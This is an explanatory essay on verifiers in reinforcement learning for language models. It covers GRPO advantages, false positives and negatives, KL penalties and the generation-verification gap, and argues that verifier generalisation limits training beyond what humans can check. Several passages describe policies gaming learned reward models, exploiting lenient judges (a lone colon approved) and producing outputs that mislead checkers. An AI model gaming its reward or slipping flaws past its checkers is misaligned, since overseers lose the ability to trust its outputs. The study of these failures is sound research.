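# Verifier generalisation as a bottleneck for reinforcement learning beyond what humans can check

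## How reinforcement learning uses a verifier

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a procedure called the *verifier* gives it a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. AI developers use this method to make language models better at mathematics, programming and other work. The model being trained is called the *policy*, or the *generator* when the emphasis is on what it produces. The verifier may be a program, a second trained model or a person. Developers don't need to show the policy how to solve a problem, but they do need a verifier that scores its outputs accurately. For problems too hard for people to check, the lack of such a verifier may limit further progress.

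### The loop

Each round of training starts with a new question. The policy, a language model, samples several answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. The verifier scores every answer. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that answers with good scores become a little more probable and the others a little less.

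*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model that learned by reinforcement learning with no human-written solutions to imitate at that stage. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, so more than five million answers had to be scored. Paying mathematicians to mark that many would have been prohibitively expensive, so programs marked them instead.

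*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) separates the source of the reward, which determines what counts as good, from the optimiser, the algorithm that turns rewards into changes in the policy and determines how large each change is. A better optimiser therefore cannot make up for a bad verifier, and will probably just train the policy into the wrong behaviour sooner.

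### Eight answers to one sum

A score of 1 for a right answer means little until one knows how the policy usually does on that question. Older methods trained a further network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the usual score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. The result of the comparison is the answer's *advantage*:

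$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all the answers to that question.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, to which the answer is 408. The policy samples eight answers; the verifier accepts three, giving each a reward of 1, and rejects five, giving each 0. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. Each accepted answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each rejected one has (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or about −0.77. A positive number pushes the answer's probability up and a negative number pushes it down. (As *OR Else* (2026) points out, the result depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing it gives +1.21 and −0.72.)

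An accepted answer is reinforced more strongly when fewer answers in its group are accepted. If the verifier had accepted only one of the eight answers, that answer's advantage would have been about +2.65. If it accepts all eight, or none, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a group with uniform scores therefore contributes almost nothing to learning, even when every answer is wrong. The method also doesn't distinguish among accepted answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that with a yes-or-no reward they all share a single advantage, so a careful derivation and a lucky guess are reinforced equally.

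The formula uses only the verifier's scores, not the number 408, so the calculation is the same when those scores are wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of verifier errors. They start from an idealised analysis in which GRPO raises the policy's success rate above that of the initial model. Because the analysis holds for any yes-or-no reward, whatever it measures, they conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

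### True reward, proxy reward and two kinds of error

The *true reward* is what the designers want. The *proxy reward* is the score the verifier gives in its place. Suppose the verifier for 17 × 24 is a program that accepts any text containing the characters "408", and it accepts three of eight answers. Two of the three give only 408, but the third is "398, 408 or 418", which a teacher would mark wrong. One of the five rejected answers is "four hundred and eight", which is correct.

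The verifier has made one *false positive*, accepting a wrong answer, and one *false negative*, rejecting a right one. The average score doesn't reveal these errors, because the verifier accepted three of the eight answers and three were right. The answer in words received −0.77 instead of +1.29. The hedged list received +1.29 instead of −0.77, so after enough rounds the policy may well learn to hedge.

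Gupta and Joshi define the false positive rate as the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts (here one in five) and the false negative rate as the share of right answers that it rejects (one in three). Other researchers report *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right, and *recall*, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. Real verifiers can make one kind of error far more often than the other. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tested three popular programs for marking mathematics and found precision above 99% but recall averaging only 86%. The programs therefore rejected about one right answer in seven, sometimes only because it was written as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours".

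A false positive that the policy can learn to trigger is an *exploitable error*, the most damaging kind in training. Accepting an answer that hedges between three numbers would be one, since any language model can write such an answer. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which some language models acting as judges approved a response consisting of a single colon.

The true reward depends on what the designers decide to count as success. A solution that reaches 408 through two mistakes that cancel out is a success if they want only the right final number, but wrong if they want sound reasoning. In the second case, a verifier that checks only the last line gives a false positive.

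### KL divergence

Developers often penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting point. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is calculated by sampling outputs from the trained policy, dividing each output's current probability by its probability under the starting policy, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. If a policy used to hedge in one answer out of a hundred and now always hedges, but the relative probabilities of its hedged answers are unchanged, each of those answers has become a hundred times more probable and the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6.

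Training then maximises the reward minus a penalty, which is the divergence multiplied by a weight. If the weight is tiny, the penalty provides little restraint. DeepSeek used a weight of 0.001 for R1-Zero, so the penalty for switching to constant hedging would have been less than 0.005, compared with advantages of around one. The team also replaced the starting model, from which divergence is measured, with the latest policy every 400 steps.

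*Tulu 3* (2024), the account of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that as the team lowered the KL penalty in training on school word problems, the model drifted further from its starting point and its average score over a broad set of tests usually fell. This is *over-optimisation*: training past the point where a rising proxy reward still raises the true reward. The penalty can limit this, but KL divergence measures only how much the policy has changed, so the penalty restrains a policy that has learned something new and true as much as one that has learned a trick to raise the proxy reward.

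### Rewards from preferences and rewards from programs

For many tasks nobody can write a program that recognises success. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dealt with this by asking people to compare. Their subjects were simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of a second or two each and picked the better one, and the researchers then fitted a *reward model*, a network that gives every clip a score, so that its scores predicted the choices:

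$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the total scores of the two clips. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of one point predicts a preference 73% of the time, and a lead of two points 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. The policy then trained against the reward model, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

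People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did. For the rest, the method relied on the reward model to extend their judgments to behaviour they had never seen. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, applied the approach to text, using a reward model trained on comparisons between two outputs for the same prompt. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

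*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* does not use a reward model. *Tulu 3*, which introduced the name, kept the older objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that gives ten points for a correct answer and zero otherwise. For word problems, the function extracted the final number and compared it with the known answer. DeepSeek checked R1-Zero's mathematics answers in much the same way and ran its code against test cases.

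DeepSeek's team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found that the policy learned to game them in large training runs. They still needed such models for general requests, where helpfulness can't be checked against a known answer, and trained one on 66,000 comparisons from another language model. But in the 1,700-step final stage of training R1, they used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 steps, because they had found that longer use could lead to the same gaming.

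*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making the task verifiable if at all possible, but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be made verifiable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, explains that learning from human preferences means inferring a hidden reward from noisy choices. When a program supplies the reward instead, the review says, the reward is fairly clean, but the policy may seldom find a successful answer.

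A *rubric* falls between the two. It is a written list of criteria that a judge, usually a language model, uses to mark an open-ended answer. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the judge decides yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights for every yes, divided by the total of the positive weights. With criteria worth 3 and 2 points and a fault worth −1, an answer that meets the first criterion and commits the fault earns (3 − 1)/5, or 0.4. The arithmetic is exact, but its inputs are still a model's judgements.

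### Whether the verifier has the answer

For outputs at the edge of human knowledge, it matters a great deal whether the verifier has a *reference answer*, a known correct answer supplied with the task. Matching one expression against another is fairly easy, though programs sometimes get it wrong. Learned verifiers can also do this. The ones that Huang and colleagues tested were given the reference answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer meant the same thing.

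Without a reference answer, the verifier has to judge the work itself. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied language models in this position in *Variation in Verification*. Each model received a problem and a proposed solution, wrote out its reasoning, and judged the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers withheld the true answers from the verifiers and used them to check the verdicts. When no person has solved a problem, the developer can't use the easier method of comparing solutions with a known answer, or measure a verifier's accuracy in the standard way, by checking its verdicts against that answer. Some rule-based verifiers avoid part of this difficulty, since a proof checker can test each step of a formal proof without knowing the proof in advance.

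### Verifier generalisation

*Verifier generalisation* is how far a verifier's judgments stay correct on outputs unlike those it was built for or trained on. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives a hopeful example. A model that has learned to solve small mazes may fail on large ones, but a model that has learned to check whether a path is correct should carry over more easily. This is plausible because a valid path through a maze of any size is a series of small legal moves. It is much less clear whether the merits of a research plan can be broken down into similarly simple parts.

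A verifier may face four kinds of change. The problems may get harder. The generator may get stronger, so that even its mistakes look competent. The subject may be new, as when a checker built for algebra is used to mark chemistry. And the outputs may be the result of *selection*, meaning that training has favoured them because similar outputs scored well.

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) built a test that varies such conditions one at a time. They trained verifiers to pick the one correct program from a set of two to five. The training programs all came from weak models, and the wrong ones failed at least half their tests. Under these same conditions, the best verifier chose correctly 88% of the time. Its accuracy was 84% with programs by stronger models, and 67% when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests. That last change made the comparisons harder,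 but the programs still came from weak models, so the result only partly represents what would happen on harder problems.

The results above all come from programming. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers have an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 in mathematics, but only 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions.

Selection, by contrast, can make training reinforce mostly wrong answers even when the verifier's error rate has not changed. Suppose the policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and the verifier accepts every right answer and one in a hundred wrong ones. The verifier is 99% accurate on a random batch of attempts. But out of a thousand attempts, it accepts one right answer and about ten wrong ones, and training makes all eleven more likely. If the ten wrong answers share a feature, the policy can learn to produce that feature, and the verifier will then accept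 more than one in a hundred wrong answers.

*Aletheia* imitated the pressure a policy puts on a verifier by editing programs so that wrong ones looked better and right ones looked worse, and its best verifier still scored 84%. But the edits were fixed in advance, while a policy keeps searching for higher-scoring answers throughout training. Huang and colleagues trained a verifier that was more accurate than off-the-shelf models on a fixed set of answers, but easier to fool once a policy was training against it.

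## Which outputs people can check, and whether checking is easier than producing

How well a verifier generalises matters most for outputs that people cannot check. An output is *human-checkable* if people can reliably tell whether it is correct with the time and help available to them. Time and help vary, so checkability comes in degrees.

### Degrees of checkability

| Degree | What a check requires | Example |
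|---|---|---|
| At a glance | A few seconds and no training | A completed 4-by-4 Sudoku |
| By an expert in hours | Specialist knowledge | A short proof in ordinary language |
| With machine help | A computer, or a model that points out possible faults | The factors of a 270-digit number |
| Only after a delay | Waiting to see what happens | The claim that a new diet improves health |
| Only through a machine-checked certificate | A formal proof that a program can test step by step | A proof too long for any referee to read |
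| Not at all | Information that nobody has | Whether a failed project had a good plan |

RSA-896 is a 270-digit challenge number for people who try to break codes. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two factors, which have 135 digits each. Anyone can start checking them with a pencil. The factors end in 919 and 489, and the product of those endings ends in 391, as RSA-896 does. Multiplying the whole factors by hand would take 18,225 single-digit multiplications, but a computer does it in a fraction of a second. Finding the factors, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, took ten days and as much computation as a single graphics processor would do in about 30 years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that the security of the internet depends on this difference in difficulty between finding factors and checking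 them.

People can sometimes judge an output correctly only after a delay, as with move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to Google DeepMind (2026), professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in the right position to win the game. Fan Hui, a professional who had earlier lost 5–0 to AlphaGo, says on Google Arts & Culture that the program calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a human player choosing that move. The win shows that AlphaGo outplayed Lee, but the judgement that move 37 was good rests on expert hindsight. AlphaGo's training, however, used the results of games, which the rules of Go determine. A reward model fitted to the commentators' first reactions would have given the move a lower score.

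A large codebase has no single place in the table, because how easily people can check an output depends on which claim about it they are checking. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that any layperson can quickly see whether a website like Instagram is working. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) says that checking whether its code is free of security holes can take exhaustive formal verification or a full audit. Help from another model can also make checking easier. Jan Leike, who worked with Christiano on learning from human preferences, explains in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a codebase written by a model, but have a much easier time judging whether a bug that another model points out is real.

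Research plans are harder to check. An expert may notice a missing control group within an hour, but has to wait for the results to learn whether the experiments work. Even then, the expert may not know whether the plan was good, because good plans sometimes fail through bad luck. A comment on John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) describes a similar problem, in which a hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product. When the product fails, the worker who made one connector cannot tell, even in hindsight, whether that connector was at fault.

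### Novel, hard to produce, hard to check

People often confuse how hard an output is to produce, how hard it is to check, and how novel it is. The factors of RSA-896 were extremely hard to produce but are easy to check, and finding them took little invention because Weis adapted existing factoring software. Wei's example of a diet of only bison and broccoli takes no effort to propose and may well be novel, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

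An output can also be beyond anything people have invented and still be easy to check. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and keeps improving the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. A short calculation shows whether any of the eleven in a proposed arrangement overlap or stick out, and whether the outer hexagon is smaller than the previous record. It doesn't show that no smaller one exists, which is much harder to establish. Reinforcement learning can therefore go well past human ability in some areas before it is limited by what people can check.

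### Wei's asymmetry and the verifier's law

Wei calls the difference in effort between solving a task and checking a solution the *asymmetry of verification*. It is large for Sudoku and for BrowseComp, a set of questions that may require searching hundreds of websites. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* reports that on BrowseComp the model GLM-4.5 used about 75 tool calls, such as web searches, to find a candidate answer and 18 to check one. The asymmetry nearly vanishes for adding two 900-digit numbers, because the checker more or less has to redo the sum. An essay full of dubious facts may take longer to check than to write.

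Preparing an answer key for a competition problem, or a good set of test cases for a program, can make checking easier. *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes between the two because tests can come with the task, whereas an answer key is privileged information that somebody must already have. This means that only tests can be used for unsolved problems.

Models can write tests too, but writing a test is itself a form of producing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that language models silently omit valid answers when they have to specify everything acceptable, so the tests they write reject too many correct alternatives. It also cites a case where models were better at generating test oracles, the parts of a test that specify what a program should do, than at classifying which oracles were correct. Whether checking is easier than producing evidently depends on what the model has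 to check, though studies usually find that it is.

From the asymmetry Wei derives the *verifier's law*: how easily developers can train AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei gives five conditions for this:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
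3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. The check makes it easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

The fifth condition helps explain why AlphaEvolve's hexagons are a better target than factoring. The score improves when a hexagon gets slightly smaller, but a number that is nearly a factor scores no better than any other wrong answer. RSA-2048, a much larger challenge number, meets the first four conditions as well as RSA-896 does, but *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that factoring it is still out of reach of ordinary computers.

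Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. This supports the half of the law about easy-to-verify tasks. But Wei also says that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks, and we can't tell from them how badly AI does on such tasks. Wei also doesn't offer a unit of verifiability, so "proportional" is best taken loosely.

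Wei's list also lacks a condition that the verifier hold up under training. His fourth condition requires only that scores track quality, and they may stop doing so once training selects for high scores. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires a verifier to be accurate, to use few resources and to be *robust under optimisation*, meaning that a generator trained to fool it cannot systematically earn reward for false claims. It argues that such verifiers exist today only where formal rules decide the matter, as in proof checking, running a program or playing a game.

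### The case against a general asymmetry

The belief that checking is generally easier than producing draws heavily on the P versus NP problem in computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that it contains problems no computer can solve quickly. Critics on the discussion forum LessWrong reply that generalising from NP is close to circular, because NP only includes problems whose solutions are easy to check, which gives no reason to expect checking to be easier than solving for other problems.

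The halting problem is a counterexample to the claim that checking an output is always easier than producing it. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it stops.

Defenders of the asymmetry answer that people who delegate work don't have to accept any program they are given. If they ask for one that halts and receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, they can send it back and ask for something more obvious. They can also demand evidence, which computer scientists call a *witness*. For a program that halts, the newsletter Computer Things suggests the number of steps it takes, since a checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it has stopped. Similarly, it is easy to make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes. Recognising such a number from the product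 alone is very hard, but it becomes easy if whoever made it also provides the primes.

Another reply is that anyone who can solve a problem can check a proposed solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing the answers. That works for a sum, which has only one right answer, but not for the task of writing a program that halts, because writing one such program doesn't show whether somebody else's halts. It also doesn't help with problems that people can't solve, which are the ones at issue here.

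Rejecting whatever looks doubtful does not protect against an adversarial producer, which looks for bad outputs that will seem sound to the checker. Critics also argue that everyday examples make checking look easier than it is. Reviewing a scientific paper, for example, seems easier than writing one partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

The defenders concede that an attacker can hide a single flaw anywhere, so the checker has to look everywhere. But they say a second machine can do the looking, and people can usually confirm a flaw once the machine has pointed to it. One defender looked at entries to a contest for programs with deliberately hidden misbehaviour, and found the misbehaviour fairly easy for a layperson to recognise after an explanation. The critics answer that confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that none remain, and that people would seldom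 notice when a flaw stayed hidden.

Both sides have a point about whether checking is easier than producing, but reinforcement learning is closer to the adversarial case than ordinary delegation is. Training favours whatever the verifier accepts, so a policy can learn to produce outputs that mislead the verifier without intending to deceive anyone. Developers could follow the defenders' advice and reject everything that isn't clearly good, but they would then also reject outputs like AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a mistake to expert Go players.

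Wentworth, one of the critics, thinks this disagreement about checking has large consequences. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that most household goods have avoidable flaws that buyers don't notice without close investigation, and that AI safety research delegated to AI would have such flaws too. As Wentworth understands him, Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, so delegation makes sense. One objection is that Wentworth's account confuses the claim that checking is hard with the claim that it is no easier than producing. Thoroughly checking a fridge may be hard but still easier than designing a better one.

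A developer choosing a verifier needs one whose scores are accurate enough for training. Showing that checking is easier than producing doesn't establish this, because a verifier can be better at judging answers than the policy is at producing them and still accept many wrong ones.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the relative claim a precise form. For a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$, the *generation-verification gap* is

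$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average true quality of the generator's outputs, and $\hat{u}_g$ is the verifier's score for an output. The function $w$ turns that score into a weight, for instance 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. With those weights, $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ keeps only the outputs that score above the threshold. The gap is the resulting improvement in average true quality.

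In the earlier example of eight answers to 17 × 24, three were right, so the average quality was 3/8. The verifier accepted three answers, two of them right, so the average after filtering was 2/3 and the gap was about 0.29. Song and colleagues also define a *relative gap*, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. The largest possible here was 5/8, so the relative gap was about 0.47. Both figures look good even though one of the three answers the verifier accepted was wrong.

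When the same model produces and checks answers, the generation-verification gap measures how much it could improve by filtering its own answers. Song and colleagues measured this gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models, sampling 128 answers per question. On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models had almost no gap, or a negative one. With some methods of prompting the model to judge answers, the relative gap grew steadily with training compute.

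Their Sudoku result is more surprising. On 4-by-4 puzzles, filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model from 8.8% correct to about 26%, but the three smaller versions gained practically nothing. Even modest models ought to have gained, because checking a finished grid is, at least in theory, far easier than filling one in. But a language model that has seldom seen a check done can be unable to do it, even if the check is simple for a computer program.

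On trivia questions, every gap was below one percentage point. Song and colleagues had expected this because they reasoned that a model either has come across a fact or hasn't, so checking adds little.

Song and colleagues also repeatedly retrained models on their own filtered answers. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of different sizes. Afterwards, the models were also less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had failed to recognise rare correct answers and so had learned not to produce them.

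### Measurements since 2025

Where researchers have known answers or a judge they trust, and so can compute the gap, the later results mostly favour checking.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models grade each step of their own solutions to frontier mathematics problems, while human annotators determined which steps were correct. On all but a few problems, each model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would score exactly its share of correct steps, so blanket approval can't explain this result, though blanket rejection could on problems where most steps were wrong.

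In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained open models on sentences about invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise each fact before they could recall it. When the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one.

Frontier models showed a similar gap. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. These figures overstate its ability to check scores, since guessing yes or no would be right half the time. For a fairer comparison, Davidson and colleagues consider two people who each propose a score, one of them correct. They calculate that GPT 5.4 would endorse only the correct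 score 70% of the time.

This seems to contradict the trivia result, but the answers came from different sources. The researchers supplied the answers in the basketball test, while Song and colleagues had each model check its own. A model that recalls the wrong name will probably also judge it to be right. A policy that supplies its own rewards also checks its own answers, so it is prone to the same error.

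*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) also found that self-checking does badly. Llama 3.3 70B, a model without special training in reasoning, produced 100 answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Its first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average. Choosing among the 100 by self-verification gave 66.9%, a slightly negative gap by Song's definition. At least one of the 100 answers was right for 91.9% of the questions, so the model usually produced a correct answer but could not reliably pick it out by self-verification. Weaver, a method that combines the scores of several imperfect verifiers, reached 87.7%. The paper's title uses "gap" differently from Song, to mean the difference between that score and 91.9%.

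Creative writing has no correct answers. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had two small Qwen3 models each write several stories for a prompt, compare them in pairs and choose the one that won most often. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the bigger model. Motwani and colleagues then used the smaller model's comparisons as rewards, and human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. This suggests that the comparisons do more than predict GPT-5.2's preferences.

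## The argument that verifier generalisation is the bottleneck

For an output at the edge of human knowledge, there may be no known answer and no judge that researchers trust. The argument that verifier generalisation then becomes the bottleneck has five premises:

1. Reinforcement learning improves only what the reward can tell apart.
2. Past the frontier of human ability, people cannot supply that reward.
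3. Exact checkers, such as answer matchers and proof checkers, cover only some valuable tasks.
4. For the other tasks, the reward must therefore come from a verifier that extrapolates beyond its training.
5. No other limit stops progress sooner.

If all five are true, better optimisers and more computing power won't help much with those other tasks until verifiers generalise better.

### Where the argument comes from

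Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published an early version of this argument in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001). He proposed a "verification principle" that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only as far as it can check that knowledge itself. He was criticising large hand-built databases of facts, and his slogan was "Never program anything bigger than your head". Such a database may contain the statement that birds have wings, but the system has no way of checking it, so people have to find every error and the database can't grow beyond what they can monitor.

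His main example was the chess computer Deep Blue, which checked each possible move by searching ahead. It couldn't search to the end of the game, so it scored the positions it reached with a function that people had tuned, and it never assessed that function. The backgammon program TD-Gammon assessed and improved its own scoring function. A policy trained against a fixed reward model is in much the same position as Deep Blue. But TD-Gammon could learn from finished games because the rules determine who wins, and Sutton's essay doesn't explain what should replace those rules when a task has none.

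Sutton returned to the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), written with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project. They want agents to learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards that come from the environment rather than from people judging actions in advance. People who score plans before anyone has tried them tend to reward the plans that look good to them. Silver and Sutton therefore accept that human judgement sets a ceiling on agents' performance, but they propose measuring consequences instead, which doesn't require a verifier that extrapolates from human judgement.

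A critical reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, disputes the original paper's claim to know, in outline, how to make agents that learn from experience follow human commands or care about human welfare. Feedback from an environment can accurately measure what happened without measuring whether anyone wanted it.

Yang and colleagues describe the retreat of human supervision as a ladder with five levels:

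| Level | What people still supply during training | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | An answer, test or preference for every task | Expert answers are expensive |
| L1 | Criteria that a reward model or judge applies to many outputs | The policy exploits the judge's biases |
| L2 | Tasks and environments, while rewards come from the model's confidence, agreement between its answers, existing references or observed outcomes | The answers share a mistake, or the tests are incomplete |
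| L3 | Broad goals, constraints and starting conditions | Machine-made tasks are invalid, too easy or too hard |
| L4 | Intent, safety limits and independent oversight | Policy and evaluator adapt to each other while real performance stalls |

The ladder classifies sources of supervision, so a higher level doesn't mean a more capable or reliable system. Yang and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1's mathematics training at L0 because every problem needed its own known answer, even though programs marked the answers. Moving up from there doesn't always require a verifier that extrapolates, since at L2 the reward can come from the result of running a program.

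### Gains from random rewards

Suppose a coin toss decides whether an answer gets a reward of 1 or 0. A right answer is then no more likely than a wrong one to have a positive advantage, and the expected advantage of both is zero. If reinforcement learning improves a model only when better answers tend to earn higher rewards, this training should produce no improvement on average.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 test. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. The random-reward gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse.

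One explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test. Gupta and Joshi report that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on new calculations that Qwen could not have seen. Correct rewards improved the model's performance, random rewards left it about the same or gave small, unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers made it collapse.

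A second explanation is *clipping*, GRPO's limit on the ratio by which one update can change a probability. If the limit is 20%, an update can raise a 1% probability only to 1.2%, but it can raise an 80% probability to 96%. Random rewards might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.

Other researchers reply that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains and that the strength of the model matters more. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also disputes the contamination explanation, at least for its own experiments, because none of its training datasets are among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math.

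In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found all of these explanations incomplete. They took one saved version of the open model OLMo-2 from the end of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict mostly web text, and another from slightly later, after the start of mid-training on more selective, task-focused data. Each version wrote answers to synthetic arithmetic problems. The researchers then trained each version on each set of answers, with identical random rewards and 16 runs per combination.

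When trained on answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When trained on answers written by the later version, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. Both learners trained on the same answers, so answer quality can't explain the difference between them. Contamination is also unlikely to explain gains on synthetic problems.

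In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random fragments of text. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every measurement. They conclude that training can bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't use reliably, if the prompt calls for it.

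The best runs make the effect look more dependable than it is. One run of the later OLMo-2 version went from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain in that group was 4.5 points. A developer who wanted to keep the 80% model would need a verifier to find it by checking its answers.

These results show that a model can improve without any information about which answers are right, but not that it can learn anything from a reward that lacks this information. The premise is more defensible as the claim that reinforcement learning *teaches* only what the reward distinguishes.

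### Whether training adds abilities

If random rewards can bring out abilities that a model already has, correct rewards may mostly do the same. Yue and colleagues argued this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts.

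Suppose, for example, that a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. After training, it always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, training raises its score from 10% to 70%. With 64 attempts, the original model solves $1 - 0.9^{64}$ of the problems, or about 99.9%, while the trained model still solves 70%. The trained model is much more useful, but it can no longer solve some problems that the original could. Song and colleagues saw a similar loss when they retrained models on the models' own filtered answers.

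*Reasoning or Memorization?* provides evidence on the other side. Qwen trained with correct rewards on the new calculations did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. This is hard to explain if training only picked out answers the model already gave fairly often, though 16 attempts is a small number for testing that.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed the question with three AI researchers in September 2026. According to Zhang's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of the debate, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said mid-training on synthetic reasoning takes models 80% of the way to their final state, so reinforcement learning starts from a high level. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, which runs a platform for training models, said a model's success on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90% during reinforcement learning.

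Whether a jump like O'Neill's counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a task per attempt will solve it at least once in 256 attempts about 72% of the time, so by the pass@k measure it probably already had the ability before the jump, even though anyone using the model would notice an enormous difference afterwards.

A verifier can reward only the answers that the policy produces, which matters more for the bottleneck argument. If the policy finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, even a perfect verifier will almost never have one to accept. Training on easier problems may raise that rate, but until it does, the policy is the bottleneck.

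### People and exact checkers at the frontier

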